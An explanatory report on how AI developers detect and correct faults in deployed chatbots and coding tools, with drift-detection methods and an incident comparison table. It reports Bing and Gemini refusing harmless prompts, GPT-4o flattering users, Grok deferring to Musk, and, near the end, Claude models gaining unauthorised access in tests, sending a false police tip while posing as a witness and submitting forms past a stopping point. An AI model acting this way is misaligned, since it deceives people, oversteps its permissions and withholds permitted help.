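If the two answers are equally likely and nothing has changed, the chance of getting $n$ identical replies is $2^{1-n}$. That is 25% for three replies and 0.2% for ten. Three replies to one prompt are therefore too few, so the researchers combined the results from five such prompts.

Both teams tested their methods on small open models that they had altered, for instance with a little extra training. They measured accuracy by the "area under the curve" (AUC), the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

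| Method | What it reads | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Tracking log probabilities | Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Prompts with tied answers | One token | 0.9 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from the second paper, which used more models, so the comparison is approximate. The difference in cost between log probabilities and algebra questions could not be due to chance, but the difference in accuracy could be, because the margins of error overlap widely.

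Someone who checks a service every hour needs far fewer false alarms than an AUC of 0.9 might suggest. Even a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year. When the first team monitored 189 live services for more than four months, it found less than one suspected change per service per year, so nearly all the alarms from such a test would have been false. The team therefore flagged a change only when $S$ rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, whose users might expect stability. It is unclear how many smaller changes it missed.

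Outsiders also struggle to find out whether a suspected change really happened. When the team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The second team found 8 lasting changes among 53 services in 23 days. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

Neither method shows whether a model has become better or worse. Both also test the API, so neither would have revealed anything wrong with Claude Code in spring 2026. To detect a fault in the harness, outsiders have to use the tool as its customers do. MarginLab, an independent group, does this by giving the latest release of Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*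 reports that the 2025 postmortem prompted the project.

With only fifty tasks a day, chance alone can move the daily score by 14 percentage points in either direction, assuming Claude normally solves half of them and each result is independent. Over the four days of the length limit, the margin would have been about 7 points, too wide to detect a 3-point drop. Over the 34 days of lower effort, it would have been about 2.4 points, so a tracker like this might have detected that change if the loss was large enough. OpenAI also estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the collection MarginLab draws from, are broken, and those that Claude would fail however well it worked cannot show a decline.

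More tasks would not have helped detect the caching bug unless the tracker resumed sessions that had been idle for an hour, as programmers do.

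## How well did the correction loops work when compared?

Claude Code's three faults lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. xAI stopped Grok's hate speech in 16 hours, while OpenAI's newest model was still mentioning goblins more than five months after staff first counted them. The table compares these cases with the others. All times run from when the faulty version reached users.

| Case | Layer at fault | Who noticed first | Developer's detection | First mitigation | Full repair | Cause published? | Did it return? |
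|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's hostility, Feb 2023 | Model and long chats | A tester in India, before launch | 8 days | 10 days | Unknown | Partly | Isolated report |
| Gemini's historical images, Feb 2024 | Adjustment to the image feature | Users | Up to 3 weeks | About 3 weeks | About 30 weeks | In outline | Unknown |
| Grok shields Musk and Trump, Feb 2025 | System prompt | Users | Unknown | Probably a few days | Probably a few days | Yes | Similar answers in April |
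| GPT-4o's flattery, Apr 2025 | Reward signals | Users | 3 days | 3 days | 5 days, for the April update only | Provisionally | Milder flattery remained |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | System prompt | Users | Unknown | About 1 day | About 1 day | Partly | None reported |
| o4-mini update, June 2025 | Model | OpenAI's monitoring software | Under 1 week | Under 1 week | Under 1 week | Unknown | Unknown |
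| Grok's hate speech, July 2025 | Prompt, perhaps also model | Users in Poland | Under 16 hours | 16 hours | A few days | Yes, but disputed | Partly, through web searches |
| Grok 4 consults Musk's views, July 2025 | Model | Users | Up to 4 days | Up to 4 days | Unknown | Partly | Related flattery in November |
| Claude's misrouted requests, Aug 2025 | Servers | Users | Unknown | 30 days | 30 days | Yes | None reported |
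| OpenAI's goblins, Nov 2025 | Reward signals and training data | OpenAI staff | Weeks, if it began with GPT-5.1 | About 4 months | Unknown | Yes | Yes, in GPT-5.5 |
| Grok's sexualised images, Dec 2025 | Product design | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed | May never have stopped |
| GPT-5.2's shortened reasoning, Jan 2026 | Setting | Unknown | Unknown | 25 days | 25 days | Only as a mistake | None reported |
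| Claude Code's lower effort, Mar 2026 | Setting | Users | Loss known in advance | 34 days (earlier notices did little) | 34 days | Yes | None reported |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, Mar 2026 | Harness | Users | Up to 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | Yes | None reported |
| Claude Code's length limit, Apr 2026 | System prompt | Anthropic's engineers | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days | Yes | None reported |
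| Grok Build's uploads, July 2026 | Harness | Users | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | None reported |

Users noticed the fault first in 11 of the 16 cases, and the developer's staff or software did so in three. One reason may be that standard tests rarely resemble ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks and found none that scored whether an answer helped the user check it. Of the four designed around longer interactions, only one fully tested the model in a realistic workflow. Finding Claude Code's caching bug, which affected only resumed sessions, required a test like that.

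### What decided the speed?

The visibility of a fault best explains how quickly the developer acted. A single reply was enough to show that something was wrong with Bing, Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok, and the developer acted within ten days in six of the seven such cases with known times. Six other cases with known times had no such obvious sign: the goblins, the misrouted requests, GPT-5.2's shortened reasoning and the three faults in Claude Code. In five of these, the developer took at least 15 days to act.

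The two exceptions have plausible explanations. Google took three weeks to pause Gemini's images of people, but it acted the same week the images went viral. Anthropic removed Claude Code's length limit after four days because its engineers were already running ablations to investigate earlier complaints. Without those complaints, the limit might have lasted much longer.

Visible faults also embarrass a company, so we can't tell from these cases whether developers acted quickly because they could see the fault or because it embarrassed the company in public.

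The layer at fault limits how fast a developer can act, but developers often took much longer than they had to. OpenAI replaced the whole GPT-4o model within five days of starting to release the bad update. Anthropic could have restored Claude Code's default effort by changing one value, but took 34 days because it first had to accept that it had made the wrong trade-off. The layer mattered more in the goblin episode, because OpenAI had already begun training the next model by the time it found the reward responsible.

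The layer where a fault occurs also seems to affect whether its repair lasts. None of the faults in settings, servers or the harness is known to have returned, while flattery, goblins and deference to Musk all persisted or reappeared in some form. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) proposes medical-style case reports for AI models that separate conditions in a model's weights from those in its instructions. It describes treating a fault in the weights with new instructions alone as "palliative at best".

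A developer can easily remove a bad prompt without fixing whatever allowed it through. xAI deleted the offending text in February, May and July 2025, and each time that text stopped affecting Grok. But the company made the same kind of mistake three times in five months, and a table that treats them as separate faults makes its record look better than it was.

The severity of the harm had surprisingly little to do with how quickly companies corrected it. xAI corrected irrelevant answers about South Africa in about a day, whereas Allan Brooks reported severe psychological harm to OpenAI without result. It is still unclear whether Grok's protections against sexualised images of real people work. Severity probably matters once people who can fix a fault know about it. OpenAI did not rush to fix the goblins, partly because they looked harmless, and xAI switched its bot off completely when it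 praised Hitler. But Brooks's complaint apparently never reached anyone who could act on it, so its seriousness made no difference.

### Gemini's false historical images

Google added image generation to its Bard chatbot in early February 2024, a week before it renamed the chatbot Gemini. The feature used a separate model, Imagen 2. Within three weeks, Google stopped the feature from producing pictures of people.

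The trouble came from an attempt to correct an older fault. Image generators learn from pictures that reflect the biases of the culture that produced them, so a generator asked for a doctor might nearly always draw a white man. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* explains that companies were rewriting users' prompts to compensate.

Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* describes how this seemed to work in OpenAI's Dall·E. A language model first expands the user's request into a longer description, and the image model draws from that. The language model might change "a group of pedestrians" to "a diverse group of pedestrians" and add detail about the street, so the user sees a varied crowd without having asked for one.

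Gemini apparently did something similar. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, it seemed to add terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to requests, including requests for paintings of America's founding fathers. Part of the evidence was a description of the system that an X user claimed to have gotten from Gemini, and such a description deserves no more trust than Grok's accounts of its own instructions. The explanation is still likely, because OpenAI had presented a technique for reducing race and gender bias in 2022, and the reporters had found signs of a similar method in Meta's image generator.

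In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the failure. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Someone who asks for football players may want a varied group, Raghavan wrote, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that. Second, the model had become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

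Raghavan did not say whether "tuning" meant rewriting prompts, training the model or both, so it is unclear which of these was at fault. The false historical images were probably possible from launch, in which case they were not a regression. The growing caution may have been a regression if it developed after the release.

Such a rule could easily pass a test. Suppose that 98 out of 100 requests for pictures of people are general, such as someone walking a dog, and the other two name a particular group or period. If adding variety improves half of the general pictures and spoils both of the specific ones, 49 get better and two get worse. A test made up entirely of general requests would show no harm. To catch the problem, Google needed to include prompts that called for no adjustment. The suspected instruction behind Grok's "white genocide" replies had the same defect, because nothing in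 it limited when it should apply.

Gemini's images went viral in the week of 19 February, and Google paused its generation of pictures of people that Thursday, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Many complaints were that Gemini downplayed or left out white people. Raghavan replied that Google had not wanted the model to refuse to depict any group, and promised to test the feature extensively before bringing it back.

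On 26 February, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have Gemini's image generation of people back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", as Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) reported. Google announced its return six months later, on 28 August, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Google's *New in Gemini* said that paying users would get it first, in English, with a new model called Imagen 3. It also said that Google had improved its test sets and asked people to try to make the system misbehave. Gemini still would not make photorealistic images of identifiable people, or any images of minors.

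Hassabis may have expected a small adjustment to be enough. The feature returned only with a new model, which suggests that a small adjustment wasn't enough, although Google may also have waited because Imagen 3 was nearly ready. The announcement gave no results for historical prompts, so we can't tell from it how well the repair worked.

The pause was still a sensible first step. It stopped the false images immediately and left the rest of Gemini available. But for six months, nobody could generate ordinary pictures of people either.

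### When a correction causes the next fault

After Microsoft stopped Bing from quarrelling with users, the chatbot refused harmless questions. Anthropic's attempt to make Claude Code less wordy also made it worse at programming. Both corrections addressed real faults but also changed behaviour that had been fine.

This is likely to happen when a developer mainly checks whether the original fault is gone. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about itself will pass a test for hostile remarks about itself, and a tool that writes shorter answers will pass a test for length. Developers also need to repeat the questions the old version handled well and look for negative flips.

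Anthropic wrote Claude Code's length limit while preparing for the wordy Opus 4.7, but also applied it to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were already in use. The company has since added guidance for its programmers to restrict such changes to the model that needs them. It also found that the limit caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing the limit alone might have missed the effect. OpenAI had similarly suspected that the changes in its April 2025 update caused harm in combination.

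Testing a correction this thoroughly takes time, and the original fault continues in the meantime. The best compromise is usually to start with a crude fix that is easy to reverse, such as switching off a feature or restoring an old prompt, and then test the lasting repair as carefully as a new release. When Grok produced hate speech, xAI could switch the bot off without knowing which instructions were responsible, but it needed to know before switching it back on.

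### What the table leaves out

Only faults that somebody noticed can appear in the table, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten faults begin on the same day. Users notice five after 3 days and the other five after 300. A researcher who draws up a table on day 100 will find five faults and an average detection time of 3 days, though the average for all ten is over 150 days.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and announced them in July. In August it discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, so the July count had been too low. The company then searched about 481 million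 transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

The table also depends heavily on what developers chose to publish. Anthropic has four rows partly because it wrote detailed postmortems. Meta and DeepSeek have none, but that doesn't show that their chatbots never got worse. A company can also make a correction look faster by choosing when to start counting, as Brad Smith did with Bing. The column for who noticed first is also open to dispute, since some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts about GPT-4o's personality before users saw the April update.

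These cases can't show how often an update goes wrong, or whether developers are getting better at preventing faults, because nobody has counted the updates that caused no trouble. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and withdrew one, which would be a failure rate of 20% if those were the only updates. But the company must also have made many smaller changes. If there were 95 of those and none went wrong, the rate would be 1%.

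### Do wider studies give a better answer?

Researchers have tried to gather broader evidence from press reports. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from many kinds of AI systems, submitted by the public and by experts. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed all 962 incidents then in the database and their 4,743 reports. Only 48 incidents, or 5%, had a report tagged as a response, meaning that a developer, a company using the system or somebody else had acknowledged the incident.

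Organisations may still have responded to the other 95%, either by repairing the fault quietly or in a statement that nobody added to the database. But the figure suggests that the cases in the table are unusual, since most of them have at least some public explanation from the developer.

A company's response can also leave out the most useful part, which is how it will prevent a similar incident. The AI Incident Database gives the example of Facebook's account of The BL, a network that used Facebook's services to manipulate people. Facebook described the incident and how it had contained it, but didn't cover prevention. Many promises in chatbot postmortems are more specific, but specific promises can also fail, as xAI's promise to monitor Grok around the clock did.

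The database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Globaia, which cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026. Far more people were using AI by then, and journalists were paying more attention to it, so the rise doesn't show that a typical system had become more dangerous. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?* also warns that the database has some sampling bias because reporting is voluntary.

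Classifying the reports consistently is another problem. MIT's tracker uses language models to classify them, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. Better classification would help people find similar cases, but it can't supply dates missing from the original articles.

Jeong's case report format would record more of the relevant details, including the exact model, its instructions, other possible causes and a plan for checking whether the condition persists. The 20 cases published so far are too few and too varied to estimate rates. Most have weak evidence by the paper's scale, only one includes a controlled experiment, and no independent team has repeated any of them. The format would be most valuable if developers filled in the reports themselves, because only they have the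 earlier models and the logs.

### What developers must report

Laws now require developers to report some of this information. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

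Both laws concern much more serious events than most of those in the table. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, so a chatbot's bad behavior could qualify. Neither law would normally cover a coding tool that forgets things or a chatbot that mentions goblins too often. California's deadline also begins only when the developer discovers the incident, so it doesn't speed up discovery.

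### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback protects future users, but it can't undo the harm that GPT-4o's advice or Grok's images had already done, so the people harmed need other help.

With an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers, the developer may not be able to protect the next user either. It can publish a better version and ask everyone to switch, but it can't change the copies they already have. If OpenAI had released GPT-4o this way, the people who campaigned to keep it could have kept it, including anyone whose delusions it was encouraging. They would also have been safe from unwanted updates, which is an advantage when an update makes the model worse.

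AI agents add another difficulty, because they can send messages, change files and fill in forms before anyone reads what they wrote. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website that passes information to the Philadelphia police. It presented itself as someone who might know about the case, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

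Claude submitted the tip during an automated test at Anthropic, not at a customer's request. The test required it to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip is therefore not evidence that Claude had got worse after release, and it doesn't belong in the table. But it shows what correction involves when a model can act on the outside world.

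Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It told the police department on 7 October, nine days after the discovery and 81 days after the tip. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Even if California's 15-day deadline had applied, Anthropic would have met it.

The useful correction was to tell the police that the tip was false, so that nobody would spend time on it. Restoring an older version of Claude would have done nothing about the tip. By luck, the police didn't need the warning, because the website had marked the tip as spam and it never reached the unit that checks such information. The safeguard that worked was the recipients' own, and a more convincing tip might have got past it.

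Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the form among several kinds of unintended action by Claude, all with "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for this tip, as far as anyone knows. But the impact was small partly because of luck, and 72 days would have been far too long if detectives had been following a false lead.

Agents therefore need more checks before they act. One option is to let them fill in a form but not submit it. An instruction alone may not be enough, because in another case Fortune describes, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Software that blocks agents from submitting forms would be more reliable. Anthropic has gone further and turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it is confident that its monitoring can catch such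 behaviour. Customers' agents still need the internet for much of their work, so the company can't protect outsiders from them this way.
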